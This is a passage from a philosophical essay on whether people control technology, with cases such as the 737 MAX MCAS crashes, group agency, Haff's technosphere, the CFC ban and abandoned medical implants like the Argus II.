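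Riku and Reko both wear their devices habitually and have come to rely on what they supply. Telakivi and colleagues observe that people will still tend to see the helmet as part of Riku, but see Reko as overpowered by a machine. They defend this difference by distinguishing what makes up a thinking system from what makes up an agent. In their view, a device is part of the agent if it supplies one of the abilities that make him an agent. This is a reasonable way to use the word "agent", but it requires finding out whether the device has helped or hindered its user before deciding whether it is part of him, so its being part of him can't be used as evidence that it helps.

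### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX are a harder test of these accounts than hammers and notebooks. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. To make it handle like its predecessors, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. If a sensor near the nose indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time.

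Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the agreement of the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. It had promised Southwest Airlines a million dollars off each aircraft if Southwest's pilots needed simulator training for the new model, so it had a strong interest in keeping the differences from the previous model small. In a 2021 agreement with American prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the regulator about MCAS.

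On 29 October 2018, the sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta gave a reading about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain brought it back up more than twenty times with a switch on his control wheel, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Another crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft on the previous flight. They cut the power to the motor that moves the tail and landed safely, without knowing that MCAS existed.

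After the crash, Boeing and the regulator warned pilots of the danger and told them to respond by cutting electric power to the motor that moves the stabilizer on the tail. The crew of an Ethiopian Airlines flight did this when a faulty sensor set off MCAS on 10 March 2019. But the engines were still close to take-off thrust, and the aircraft was flying too fast for the crew to move the stabilizer back with the hand wheel. They restored the electric power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crash killed 157 people, bringing the total for the two crashes to 346. American investigators later argued that the crew could still have recovered by using the existing procedures.

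MCAS was not part of the pilots' minds by any test that Clark and Chalmers proposed. The Lion Air crew had never consulted it or accepted anything from it, and had not heard of it. But it was part of the system that flew the aircraft. Hanson would therefore say that the pilots, software and sensor together flew the aircraft into the sea, and it is true that none of them would have done so without the others. Regulators around the world grounded the whole fleet, which also fits his view of remedies because it broke up every combination of pilot and MCAS. However, his view works badly as an account of responsibility. It counts the captain among those responsible, though he spent his last minutes fighting the software, and it does not help an engineer decide what to change.

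On Giere's account, only people acted. The captain acted to keep the nose up, but the software pushed it down when it applied the engineers' rule to a false reading, a result everyone at Boeing would have wanted to avoid. The dive was therefore an effect of what people had done, but it was not anybody's action. This account rightly directs attention to the people who chose to rely on a single sensor and those who left MCAS out of the manual. But the pilots were not in control just because they were the only agents on board.

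Control depended on what people knew and when. Boeing had control before either aircraft took off, when it could have made MCAS compare both sensors, as it did in the later redesign. Once an aircraft was in the air, Boeing could do nothing. The Lion Air captain could have stopped MCAS with switches beside his seat only if he had known to use them, and he didn't. The crew who flew the aircraft before him found the right switches, so they had control without understanding what they were controlling. The Ethiopian crew knew about the switches and used them, but by then stopping the motor was no longer enough to save the aircraft. The airlines could have grounded their aircraft at any time, but before the first crash they had no more reason to than the pilots had, and no one could refuse a system they had not heard of.

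### Being part of a mind and being under control

The crew's trouble with MCAS might seem to support the extended mind thesis as an account of power. The software was foreign to the pilots, and they could not overcome it. If it had been as much a part of their minds as Otto's notebook is of his, perhaps they could have controlled it. Mirko Farina and Andrea Lavazza made a similar argument in 2022. They held that once a person has consciously taken a device into her mental life, it is part of her and so no longer threatens her control over herself.

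The inference from part to control fails, for reasons that don't depend on whether minds really extend:

1. A man with a compulsion to wash his hands has an urge that is part of his mind. He knows that his hands are clean and wants to stop, but he can't. So being part of a person's mind is not sufficient for being under that person's control.
2. A hammer lies outside the carpenter's mind. She can stop in the middle of a swing, choose another nail or put the hammer down. So being part of a person's mind is not necessary for being under that person's control either.
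3. Therefore, showing that a tool is part of someone's mind does not show that she controls it, and showing that it is not part of her mind does not show that she lacks control.

The same examples apply to power. The compulsion takes up hours the man would rather spend on something else, while the hammer drives the nails the carpenter wants to drive.

One objection is that the compulsion is not really the man's own. Harry Frankfurt suggested something similar in 1971. He thought that a drug addict who hates his craving and wishes it would not move him could in a sense disown it. Robert Clowes has proposed a similar condition for tools, that a device counts as part of someone's mind only if she can inspect and revise it to some extent. Under this condition, being part of a mind does imply some control. But we then have to establish that she controls the device before we can call it part of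 her mind, so the extended mind thesis adds nothing to what we already knew.

The condition is also too strict for ordinary minds. Two lines of equal length look unequal if one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other has them pointing inwards, even to someone who has just measured them. She can't revise how they look, though seeing is surely something her mind does.

A defender might instead object to the hammer example, since a skilled carpenter feels the nail through the hammer and some philosophers would count it as part of her while she works. A stopcock avoids this objection. A householder may touch hers once in ten years and feel nothing in particular about it, but when a pipe bursts she can use it to shut off the water for the whole house. Familiarity with the stopcock would give her more control only by helping her find it.

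If a tool is part of a person's mind, that can still be evidence that she controls it. People can often correct tools that they have chosen for themselves and always have with them, and Clark was probably right that brains do most of the choosing. But this evidence can mislead, and we can usually check control directly by asking whether the person would notice a mistake, know how to stop the process and have time to stop it. The answers are the same whether we call Reko's assistant a part of his mind or an aid to it. Telakivi and colleagues similarly observe that a person's agency depends on her tools in either case.

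The best defense of the view that the boundary matters is one Clark and Chalmers hinted at, that it changes what counts as harm to a person. If the law treated interference with such a device as an injury, that might protect people who depend on something that others can take away. But that right would limit what other people may do to the device, and its owner could have the right without being able to direct the device, just as the man with the compulsion has a right not to have his brain tampered with but can't stop washing his hands.

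## Organisations and the technosphere as systems with human parts, 2011–2023

A person can be part of a larger system, just as a tool can be part of a person. The engineers who designed the 737 MAX, for example, were part of Boeing. Some writers have argued that technological power belongs to these larger systems. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued that organisations such as companies, courts and states can be group agents, with aims and judgements that are not simply those of their members. Peter Haff, a physicist who taught geology and engineering at Duke University, made the much bolder claim that the world's people and artefacts form one physical system, which he called the technosphere, and that this system had become autonomous.

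### A harbour board that contradicts itself

Suppose a harbour board has three members. They have agreed to deepen the channel if and only if larger ships will come (*p*) and the sea wall will survive the dredging (*q*). They vote on each question separately.

| | *p*: ships will come | *q*: wall will survive | *p* and *q*: deepen the channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
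| Carla | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

By two votes to one each time, the board holds that the ships will come, that the wall will survive, and that these are not both true. Its views are therefore inconsistent, even though each member's views are consistent.

A different voting rule would not help, because no rule can count every member equally, apply the same standard to every statement, and always give the board a complete and consistent set of answers. If a rule meets the first two conditions, only the number of members who accept a statement can matter. The statements *p*, *q* and "not both *p* and *q*" each have two supporters, so the board must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, it holds that *p* is false, *q* is false and both are true, which is also a contradiction. List and Pettit had proved a general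 version of this result in 2002.

The board therefore has to give something up. It could vote only on whether to dredge. It would then decide against dredging but could not explain why, since a majority accepts each reason for dredging. Or it could vote only on *p* and *q* and act on the result, but it would then dredge against the judgement of two of its three members. It could also leave questions open until everyone agrees, but it would then rarely decide anything.

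A board that votes on each of its reasons separately can even make a decision that every member opposes. If there is a third condition, that the bank will lend the money, and each of the three members doubts a different condition, then every condition passes by two votes to one. The board dredges although all three members think it shouldn't. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that an organisation's attitudes may depend entirely on its members' attitudes without matching them on each issue.

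So a board can hold a view that none of its members holds, but the members haven't necessarily lost control of the board. They chose the procedure, and when the secretary reads out the result, they can see that nobody wants it and vote again. List and Pettit considered groups that take a straw vote, notice a contradiction and decide which judgement to give up. This is much harder in a large organisation. If one committee settles *p* in March, another settles *q* in June and a third signs the dredging contract in September, there may be no meeting at which anyone could notice the problem.

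### Companies and states as artificial agents

According to List, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. A brewery can meet all three conditions. Its sales records show that people are buying less stout, its budget sets a profit target, and its managers respond by brewing more lager. List argues that we have reason to believe in such agents because social scientists need them to explain what organisations do. Economists explain a firm's behaviour by its pursuit of profit, whereas attributing beliefs to a volcano does not help anyone understand it. List does not count workers on strike as a single agent, because the individual strikers are the ones who act.

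He rightly calls this justification provisional, since a description can be useful without being literally true. For example, a chess player may find it helpful to think that a simple chess program wants to bring its queen out early. But a brewery is a better candidate for having aims, because it has a written target that people consult and the board can change. A company can therefore hold power in the sense used here.

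List suggests that group agents are a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. The political theorist David Runciman developed a similar idea in *The Handover* (2023). Drawing on Thomas Hobbes, who described the state as an artificial man in 1651, he argued that people had begun handing decisions to artificial agents centuries before they had computers. Modern states and companies can outlive everyone in them and keep commitments that no living person made. In 2015, for example, the British government paid off the last of the money it had borrowed in 1835 to compensate slave owners.

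A state differs from a machine in a way that matters for control, because its human parts can understand what it is doing and refuse to go along with it. On the night of 9 November 1989, crowds gathered at the Berlin Wall after an official mistakenly announced that East Germans could cross at once. Harald Jäger, the officer in charge at one crossing, could get no clear orders from his superiors and told his guards to open the gates. Jäger happened to be in a position where his decision had a large effect. Most people who refuse an order achieve less, because the organisation can replace them.

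List names three roles that can make members answerable for what an organisation does. Managers and officials carry out its actions; directors, shareholders and regulators authorise them; and founders and policy makers design the organisation. People in these roles are also best placed to control it, but only if they know what is going wrong and can act in time.

The loss of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* in 1987, an example List takes from Pettit, shows how an organisation can separate knowledge of a danger from the authority to act on it. The ship left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized within minutes, killing almost two hundred people. Captains at the company knew about the danger and had asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut. They could not order one themselves, and the managers ashore who could did not take the danger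 seriously and turned down the request.

A manslaughter prosecution of the company later collapsed because English law then required prosecutors to find a senior person who was guilty of the offence. List argues that the company itself should bear responsibility in such cases, since otherwise nobody would answer for part of the harm. That is a good reason to change the law, but the missing safeguard was a light that particular people could have installed.

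How much power members keep depends mostly on the kind of organisation. Three partners who own and run a bakery can quickly agree to change its aims, but a nurse whose pension fund holds shares in an airline has no such power over the airline, and may not know that she owns any of it.

### Haff's technosphere

In *Technosphere*, Haff (2023) lists most of the world's people, farm animals, computers, works of art, armies and nation states among the contents of the technosphere. He presents it as a new sphere of the earth, alongside the atmosphere, the waters, the rocks and living things. Nobody designed it. It grew through countless local decisions, much as markets, in Adam Smith's view, produce results nobody intended. In an interview with Hörl, Haff granted that people control technology locally, but said that on a large scale they are like molecules carried along by a wave.

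Haff (2014), in *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene*, summed up the relation between people and this system in six rules. A bank and its customers can illustrate most of them:

1. **Inaccessibility.** Large parts of the technosphere cannot directly influence the people in it. A bank can reach a customer only through a clerk, a letter or a screen.
2. **Impotence.** Most people cannot significantly influence large technological systems. One customer's complaint doesn't change the bank's lending policy.
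3. **Control.** A person cannot control a technological system that has more behaviours than he has.
4. **Reciprocity.** A person can interact directly only with systems of his own size. He can argue with the clerk but not with the bank.
5. **Performance.** Most people must do at least some work that supports the technosphere's metabolism, meaning its intake and use of energy and materials.
6. **Provision.** The technosphere must provide most people with surroundings in which they can survive and do this work.

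Haff's rules have exceptions, and he limited several of them to "most humans". Ribeiro Mendes (2021), in *Does the Sustainability of the Anthropocene Technosphere Imply an Existential Risk*, points out that a few saboteurs can black out part of a country. Such saboteurs would greatly influence the grid, though they could not run it.

The rules of performance and provision describe an exchange between a system and its parts. In *3.5 The Rule of Provision*, a 2018 Duke University blog post, Haff gave the example of a student who helps to keep the university going by attending classes and paying fees, and in return gets an education and better prospects. If she refuses to take her exams, the university can expel her. Haff described a shirt and its buttons in the same terms. The shirt provides strong thread and buttonholes of the right size, and each button helps to hold the shirt together until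 the button cracks and is thrown away.

The student, unlike a button, can campaign against the fees or leave to become a plumber. Haff would answer that plumbers are parts of the technosphere too. This is true on his definition, but the definition also means that hardly anything a person might do would count as leaving the technosphere.

The rule of provision guarantees people little. A mine that relies on pit ponies has to feed them, but its owners can still keep them underground for most of their lives. Even this guarantee lasts only while the system needs people's work, which is why later writers worried about gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over institutions that no longer need human work and judgement.

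Haff was right that people depend heavily on the arrangement. Organism-zero's *Hierarchical Transitions + the Rules of the Technosphere* quotes his estimate that the human population was perhaps ten million before technology and is nearly ten billion today. He inferred that about 999 in every 1,000 people owe their existence to technological systems. The estimate is crude, but billions would die without modern farming and transport. People therefore cannot give up technology as a whole, as the writer who feared machines in *Erewhon* said of steam, but they may still be able to change or give up a particular technology.

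### Ashby's law in a greenhouse

Haff's rule of control rests on the work of W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, which he set out in 1956, a controller with only a few possible responses is limited in what it can achieve.

A gardener wants her greenhouse to be equally warm every night. Its heater has three settings, which raise the temperature by 0, 4 or 8 degrees, and the temperature outside at night may be any whole number from 0 to 11 degrees. She therefore has 3 responses to 12 possible disturbances, and must use at least one setting for four or more outside temperatures. Each of those produces a different temperature inside, so at least 12/3 = 4 outcomes remain. She can get down to exactly four by adding 8 degrees when it is between 0 and 3 outside,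 4 degrees when it is between 4 and 7, and nothing when it is warmer, which keeps the greenhouse between 8 and 11 degrees.

More generally, if different disturbances always lead to different outcomes under the same response, then *D* disturbances and *R* responses leave at least *D*/*R* outcomes. Ashby summarised this by saying that only variety can destroy variety.

Haff argued that the technosphere probably has more ways of behaving than anyone trying to control it knows about or can regulate, and concluded that it is effectively autonomous. The premise is surely true, but the conclusion follows only if controlling something means determining everything it does. If the gardener grows lettuces that do equally well anywhere between 8 and 11 degrees, the four remaining outcomes are equivalent for her purposes. If her plants are safe as long as the temperature never falls below 8 degrees, she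 can meet all twelve disturbances with one response by leaving the heater on high all winter, though this wastes fuel. A controller therefore needs enough responses to keep the system within the limits that matter, which may be far fewer than the system has behaviours.

Controllers can also get help. The gardener could install a thermostat that makes finer adjustments while she sleeps, and Ashby discussed how people can amplify their ability to regulate things in this way. Haff's rule is about what one human being can control, but people usually control large systems together, as the ship's crew did when it worked out its position. Haff anticipated this example. He wrote, as Ribeiro Mendes reports, that the technosphere is "not a giant version of a navy ship", because people can control a system only if it has been designed to suit their abilities, and nobody designed the technosphere. This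 makes control of the whole unlikely, but it doesn't rule out control of the parts that people did design, such as power grids.

Ashby's law supports a more modest claim than Haff's. People may have good control over the outcomes they already watch but none over those they have yet to discover. The gardener knows what might go wrong because cold nights are familiar. People who introduce a new technology often don't know what might go wrong, and they cannot prepare a response to something nobody has thought of. Haff stressed that the technosphere's future partly depends on knowledge that people do not have yet.

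### Lasting and having a purpose

In 2023 Haff added a rule of agency, under which every system has the intrinsic purpose of ensuring its own survival. He said that this purpose did not require consciousness or intention. In the interview, he had already described the technosphere as trying to survive and doing whatever was in its own interests.

Many things last without trying to. A whirlpool below a weir may keep its shape for years while its water changes every few seconds, but only because the river keeps flowing over the same stones. A power grid, by contrast, has circuit breakers that cut off a damaged line before the damage spreads, but the purpose belongs to the engineers who installed them to keep the lights on. A company can even decide not to survive, for example by selling its factories and returning the money to its shareholders.

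The technosphere contains many circuit breakers and companies, but as a whole it has no records of its own condition, no budget and no board that could revise its decisions. By List's conditions for agency, it is therefore more like a volcano than a brewery.

Haff's definitions make his claim about purpose hard to test. Duke University's *3.4 The Rule of Performance* defines a system as a set of parts that use up energy through their collective behaviour, and treats this use of energy as the system's basic function. Haff conceded that this looked circular, because anything that counts as a part then supports the system by definition. His next chapter, which includes *4.1 What is a part?*, repeats the problem by defining a part as something that cooperates with other parts to help sustain their system. Under these definitions, a man who blows up a pylon has either stopped being a part of the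 technosphere or is somehow sustaining it, so no observation could show a part working against the whole.

Duke University's *3.1 What I mean by a system* also grants that descriptions of systems are subjective. If so, one observer may describe the oil industry and the health service as two systems, each with the purpose of surviving, while another describes them as parts of a single system with one purpose, even though nothing in the world has changed. A company's aims don't depend on an observer in this way, because its directors and employees can look them up.

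Gaian Systems' *Humanizing the Technosphere* (2019) objects that Haff never shows that the technosphere has operational closure, the property of systems, such as living cells, that keep renewing themselves inside a boundary they also produce. The essay concludes that Haff's claim of autonomy fails and that responsibility for the technosphere returns to people. The criticism of Haff is sound, but the conclusion about people needs more support, because a system can lack operational closure and still be beyond people's control, as an avalanche is for the skiers in its path.

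The historian of science Jürgen Renn raises a more practical worry in *Metamorphosis of the technosphere*. He warns against "subject swapping", treating some larger power, such as Fate or Nature, as the one that acts. If the technosphere acts, then no particular person refused the captains' request for a light. Renn prefers the name "ergosphere", from the Greek word for work, because it is a reminder that people made these systems through their labour and may be able to reshape them.

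Haff's view still has defenders. *Does the technosphere exist?* (technosphere.blog, 2025) calls the impression of human control a "pre-scientific delusion" and notes that the technosphere creates new substances and even new physical phenomena, such as lasers. But physicists built the first laser on purpose, after others had worked out on paper how to do it.

If the technosphere has no aims, it cannot hold power in the sense that a company can, however large its effects. This is only partly good news, because people can bargain with or sue a company that gains the power they lose, but they have no such recourse when nobody gains it, as happened with the farmers who switched to tractors.

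### Banning the chemicals that destroy ozone

Donges, Lucht and colleagues (2017), in *The technosphere in Earth system analysis*, call Haff's view extreme. They agree with him that technology strongly limits what people can do, partly because sunk investment gives it what Hughes called momentum. They mainly object that he leaves out people's ability to think about their situation and act differently as a result.

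Renn explains that Haff borrowed his method from statistical physics. A researcher can describe motorway traffic by the density of cars and ignore the individual drivers, which may be enough to predict a traffic jam. But drivers, unlike molecules in a wave, can respond to a prediction. If the radio broadcasts it, some drivers will leave later or take another road, and the jam may never form.

Donges and colleagues also think that Haff paid too little attention to the social bodies between one person and a worldwide technology. Someone who wants to change the chemical industry cannot do much alone, but she may be able to influence a government, which can. They use the term macro-agency for the ability of states and other large social bodies to direct large technologies. It arises from what individuals do but also depends heavily on earlier decisions and on the rules these bodies have set themselves,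 as the harbour board found.

One of their examples is the worldwide ban on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. Two years later, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which they have strengthened several times since. Every member of the United Nations has joined the treaty, which limits production, restricts trade with countries outside it, and has a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change.

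The United Nations' 2022 scientific assessment found that countries had phased out nearly 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances that the treaty bans. It projected that, if current policies stay in place, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 over the rest of the world.

The treaty has also survived cheating. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again within a few years.

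This is control, because people noticed a harmful process and redirected it before most of the harm was done. They had to measure a small number of gases and replace the products that contained them. They did not need to match every behaviour of the chemical industry, just as the gardener did not need twelve heater settings.

The case also shows that people can do little about outcomes they are not watching. Companies had been selling CFCs for more than forty years before anyone warned of the danger to the ozone layer. Many of them then switched to hydrofluorocarbons, which do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments had to agree to cut those as well.

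A defender of Haff could reply that the CFC ban never threatened the technosphere. Haff accepted that people can influence the technosphere and held only that it tends to resist attempts to compromise its function. Refrigerators kept running on other gases. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, opposed controls for years and began to support an international limit in 1986, when it could expect to sell the substitutes. These points are fair, but they leave Haff with the much weaker claim that people can change what the technosphere is made of and what it emits, and meet serious resistance only when they try to make it smaller.

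### Energy and Haff's reply

Energy use is the best evidence for this weaker claim. The world used nearly twice as much energy in 2023 as in 1987, the year of the Montreal Protocol. According to the International Energy Agency, demand rose another 2.2 per cent in 2024, faster than the average over the previous decade. Governments have made several agreements since 1992 to limit greenhouse gases, yet carbon dioxide emissions from energy reached a record in 2024.

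Haff explained the growth by saying that when energy is plentiful, a system has more ways to increase its energy use than to keep it fixed. He did not count these ways, and it isn't clear how anyone could. Having more ways to increase its use also doesn't mean that a system will do so. Many households keep to a budget, even though there are many more ways to overspend than to spend exactly what they earn.

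A simpler explanation is that people want what energy provides. Much of the growth has come from countries where families have been buying their first refrigerator or motorcycle. In Britain, energy use fell by more than a quarter between 2000 and 2023, although part of the fall came from importing goods that British factories used to make. Growth in energy use is weak evidence that the system compels people, because it would also happen if they were getting what they wanted.

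The rise in emissions is stronger evidence, since governments had agreed they wanted to stop it. But competition and dependence can explain it without a technosphere that resists. A country that burns cheap coal gains an advantage over rivals that don't. Nearly everything people do also depends on energy, whereas only a few industries depended on CFCs, and they could buy substitutes.

Haff saw a dilemma. He thought better lives, and preparations for disasters such as pandemics, require ever more energy. But growth in energy use cannot continue indefinitely. At 2 per cent a year, energy use doubles in about 35 years and grows more than sevenfold in a century. Haff feared that harmful side effects would eventually come faster than people could adapt to them, and that the technosphere would then collapse.

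Haff proposed a short-term compromise in which people would support growth in energy use while the technosphere directed the energy to uses such as medicine and removing carbon from the air. It is hard to see who could agree to this on the technosphere's behalf. In practice, people would have to bargain with governments and companies. If people succeeded in directing the world's energy to the uses they preferred, they would have a kind of control that Haff said they lacked.

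Donges and colleagues had written that Haff's view was incompatible with efforts at sustainable development. Haff replied briefly that only a detached look at physical necessity can show which goals are achievable. He was right that a theory can be discouraging and still be true, but he did not address their counterexample, the ban on CFCs. No physical law he cited ruled out that ban, and Ashby's law doesn't rule out limiting emissions either.

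Their view also has a gap, because a government's power to shut down an industry gives citizens control of that industry only if they have some control over the government. Donges and colleagues also cite Germany's decision to give up nuclear power, a case where citizens had a good deal of control over the government. After decades of protest, a government that included the Green party agreed with the power companies in 2000 to phase out nuclear power. A later government extended the reactors' lives in 2010 but reversed itself within months, after the accident at Fukushima in Japan and large demonstrations in Germany. The last three German reactors closed in April 2023.

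## Extensions that other people own or turn against their users, 2012–2024

Clark and Chalmers ended their paper by suggesting that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes matter as much as interfering with the person. This had little bearing on Otto, since nobody else had a use for his notebook. By the 2010s, many people were using devices to remember, to find their way and, in a few cases, to see. Companies designed and updated these devices and could stop supporting them. Some philosophers began to ask what a person loses when somebody damages or withdraws such a device. Others asked what happens when its designers want something that its user does not.

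### Damaging a device and injuring its user

Carter and Palermos, in *The Ethics of Extended Cognition*, turned the closing remark into an argument about the law of assault:

1. Intentional harm to a part of a person that is responsible for her mental or other faculties is a personal assault.
2. A device can be such a part, if it is properly integrated into her thinking.
3. So deliberately damaging such a device is plausibly an assault, and more than damage to her property.

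Their test for integration requires person and device to keep affecting each other, as when someone works through a long calculation on paper and each line she writes changes what she thinks of next. A list of phone numbers fails the test because information only flows from the list to the person. Otto's notebook also looks doubtful by this test on the days when he only looks up an address.

Carter and Palermos illustrate the test with two laptops that a hacker has ruined. One is new, but the owner of the other has spent two years arranging its folders, shortcuts and settings to suit the way he works. They conclude that only the second owner has been assaulted.

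Their other example is Neil Harbisson, a British artist born without colour vision, who wears a device anchored in his skull that turns colours into sounds. In 2004 he persuaded the British passport authorities to let him wear it in his photograph. In 2012 police officers at a demonstration thought he was filming them and tried to pull it off. Suppose they had damaged it so that each colour produced the wrong sound, without otherwise hurting him. Carter and Palermos say that only a prejudice in favour of flesh would make us call this damage to property.

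Most people would probably agree about Harbisson, but wrenching at something fixed to a man's skull is assault under any theory. The laptop case depends on the first premise, which has little support. Carter and Palermos rely on an English precedent that bodily injury may include injury to parts of the body "responsible for his mental and other faculties". They think this leaves open what those parts are made of. But the sentence is explicitly about parts of the victim's body, and the court was deciding whether psychiatric illness can count as bodily harm. The precedent would cover a laptop only if the laptop were already part of its owner's body.

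The seriousness of the harm doesn't establish whether a device is part of its user. If someone smashes a woman's wheelchair, she may be unable to leave her house. A court can treat this as far worse than smashing her garden chair without deciding that the wheelchair is part of her. It is worse because she depends on the wheelchair and can't quickly get another that fits.

Carter and Palermos consider the objection that devices, unlike limbs, are replaceable. They answer that, by that reasoning, if artificial legs ever worked as well as natural ones, cutting off a person's leg would be mere damage to property, which is absurd. They also concede that people can now replace most hardware in a few hours if they have a copy of their software and settings. So they shift their concern to attacks on online accounts and the backups stored in them, and suggest that firms such as Google and Apple may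 owe their users more than anyone has supposed. They claim only that the idea deserves serious consideration.

Chalmers later went further, writing that stealing a smartphone is more like assault than theft if the phone is part of its owner (quoted in Stronge, 2026, *The ethics of extension*). Palermos extended the argument to mental privacy and personal integrity in a 2025 book, *Cyborg Rights*. Capriati (2026), in *Review of Cyborg Rights. Extending Cognition, Ethics, and the Law*, worries that this could treat unlike things as the same. Ruiz Rivera, in *Personal assault, property damage, and the hypothesis of extended cognition*, examines whether a good fit with legal and moral judgements might in turn count in favour of extended cognition. The wheelchair example suggests that it would not count for much, because dependence explains the same judgements.

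### Why the police need a warrant to read a phone

Carter and Palermos saw a United States Supreme Court decision as a shift in their direction. The decision covered two cases. In the first, a police officer stopped David Riley for driving with expired registration tags, and police then found two handguns under the bonnet. They took his smartphone and searched it without a warrant. Photographs on it linked him to an earlier shooting, and he received a sentence of fifteen years to life. In the second case, police used the call log on Brima Wurie's flip phone to find his apartment, where they found drugs and a gun.

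American police may usually search what an arrested person is carrying, to protect themselves and preserve evidence. In *Riley v. California* (2014), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that this power does not extend to the data on a phone. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a visitor from Mars might take phones for "an important feature of human anatomy". Carter and Palermos compare his remark to Clark's argument about Martian memories.

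Only the ruling's remark about the Martian sounds like extended cognition. The Court's reasons were that data cannot injure an officer, that a phone may hold years of messages and pictures, and that these reveal far more about a person than the contents of his pockets used to. It gave Wurie's flip phone the same protection as Riley's smartphone. It would presumably also have protected a phone bought that morning, so the difference between the two laptops would not have affected the result.

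The ruling also protects the privacy of a phone's contents but not the owner's access to them. According to The Nation's *Supreme Court Issues a Forceful Ruling for Privacy in the Digital Age*, Roberts wrote that phones hold "the privacies of life" and told the police to "get a warrant". Once they have one, they can read everything on the phone. If Otto kept his memories on a phone and the police locked it in an evidence room unread, they would stay private, but he couldn't use them to find the museum.

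The constitutional rule behind the decision also limits only what the government may do, so lawyers suing Facebook for tracking people's browsing needed other laws to hold the company to account. Kiesel Law's *In Re Facebook Internet Tracking Litigation* (2014), a notice to the court hearing their case, dated the day after the ruling, still cites the justices' remark that a person's browsing history can reveal private worries, such as a search for the symptoms of a disease.

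### The Argus II

For most people who depend on a device, its maker going out of business is a greater threat than hackers or the police. The Argus II was an implant for people blinded by retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease of the retina. A camera on a pair of glasses sent video to a processor on the wearer's belt, which reduced it to a pattern of 60 dots. The glasses transmitted the pattern to 60 electrodes on the retina, and the wearer saw flashes in shades of grey.

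An *IEEE Spectrum* investigation that StatNano (2022) republished traces the history of a retinal implant made by Second Sight, a Los Angeles company. The implant won approval in Europe in 2011 and in the United States in 2013. Second Sight charged Americans about $150,000 for the device. One patient put the total cost with surgery and training at $497,000, though insurers typically paid most of it. More than 350 people received the implant, and the benefit varied greatly. Jeroen Perk, a Dutchman, took up skiing and archery. Linda Kirk found the flashes of light distracting and stopped using hers after a couple of years.

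If Carter and Palermos are right, the case for counting this device as part of its wearer's mind is stronger than it is for most devices. The wearer scans a scene by moving her head. Each movement changes the pattern she sees, and the pattern guides her next movement.

Second Sight lost money even at that price. On 18 July 2019 it wrote to tell patients that it was phasing out the Argus to concentrate on a brain implant, but would keep a full support team and had secured the supplies patients needed. The following March it laid off most of its remaining staff, and within weeks it was auctioning its equipment, without telling any of the patients. One patient, Ross Doerr, found out when he rang his therapist and learned that she had lost her job. That year he developed severe vertigo, and his doctor ordered an MRI to rule out a brain tumour. The MRI's magnetic field can interact with the implant,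 so hospitals had to consult Second Sight first, but nobody there answered. Doerr had a different scan, which found nothing, but he was still unsure whether he had a tumour.

Perk dropped his processor in November 2020 and it shattered. He asked other patients and doctors in Europe for parts, and by February he could use the implant again. Second Sight raised $57.5 million from investors in June 2021 but promised to focus on the brain implant. It wrote to Argus users about a limited stock of spare glasses and processors only after the reporters contacted it.

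Nobody can repair the part of the Argus II implant that sits inside the eye. Strickland and Harris (2022), in *Blind Patients With Eye Implant Left In The Dark*, add that it was unclear who had a legal duty to support the patients. In 2022 Second Sight, the implant's maker, agreed to merge with a company developing a drug implant. Foundation Fighting Blindness' *Second Sight Agrees to Merger to Maintain Retinal and Cortical Prostheses Programs* (2022) mentions plans for limited continued support. Neurotech Reports' *Vendors Report Progress with Cortical Visual Prosthetics* identifies the merged company as Vivani Medical and confirms the end of the Argus II.

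While the implant worked, Perk decided where to look and where to go, and he could take the glasses off whenever he liked. The added capacity was his and he used it for his own ends, so it was also power. But the company decided how the processor turned video into dots, and the upgrades it had talked about, from 60 dots to about 250, never came. Second Sight could also eventually end its patients' sight just by no longer maintaining the system, without having to collect anything, as the owner of a hired excavator would.

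Patients could refuse the Argus II before surgery, but removing it afterwards meant another operation. Barbara Campbell's implant failed in a New York subway station in 2013, when the company was still in business and trying to help. She decided that removal was too risky and still has the dead implant in her eye. Some of these losses, including hers, came from crude technology and would have happened under any owner.

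The argument about assault does not apply to these patients, because it covers only intentional harm, and nobody at Second Sight set out to make them blind again. In a blog post on the case, Anders Sandberg asked what responsibility a company has for keeping devices working once they become part of people. A duty not to interfere with someone's eye is much weaker than a duty to keep it working. A promise such as the one in the 2019 letter might create the second duty, but it would bind the company just as much if the implant were only an aid. A company with no money might also be unable to keep that promise.

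### An epilepsy implant that its wearer wanted to keep

The Argus patients kept their implants and lost the company behind them. Rita Leggett, an Australian, lost the implant as well.

NeuroVista, a company in Seattle, developed a system to warn people of epileptic seizures. Electrodes on the surface of the brain sent recordings to a unit in the chest, which passed them to a hand-held device. The device showed a red light when a seizure was likely, a white light when the risk was moderate and a blue light when it was low. In 2010 and 2011, surgeons in Melbourne implanted the system in fifteen people with seizures that drugs had failed to control.

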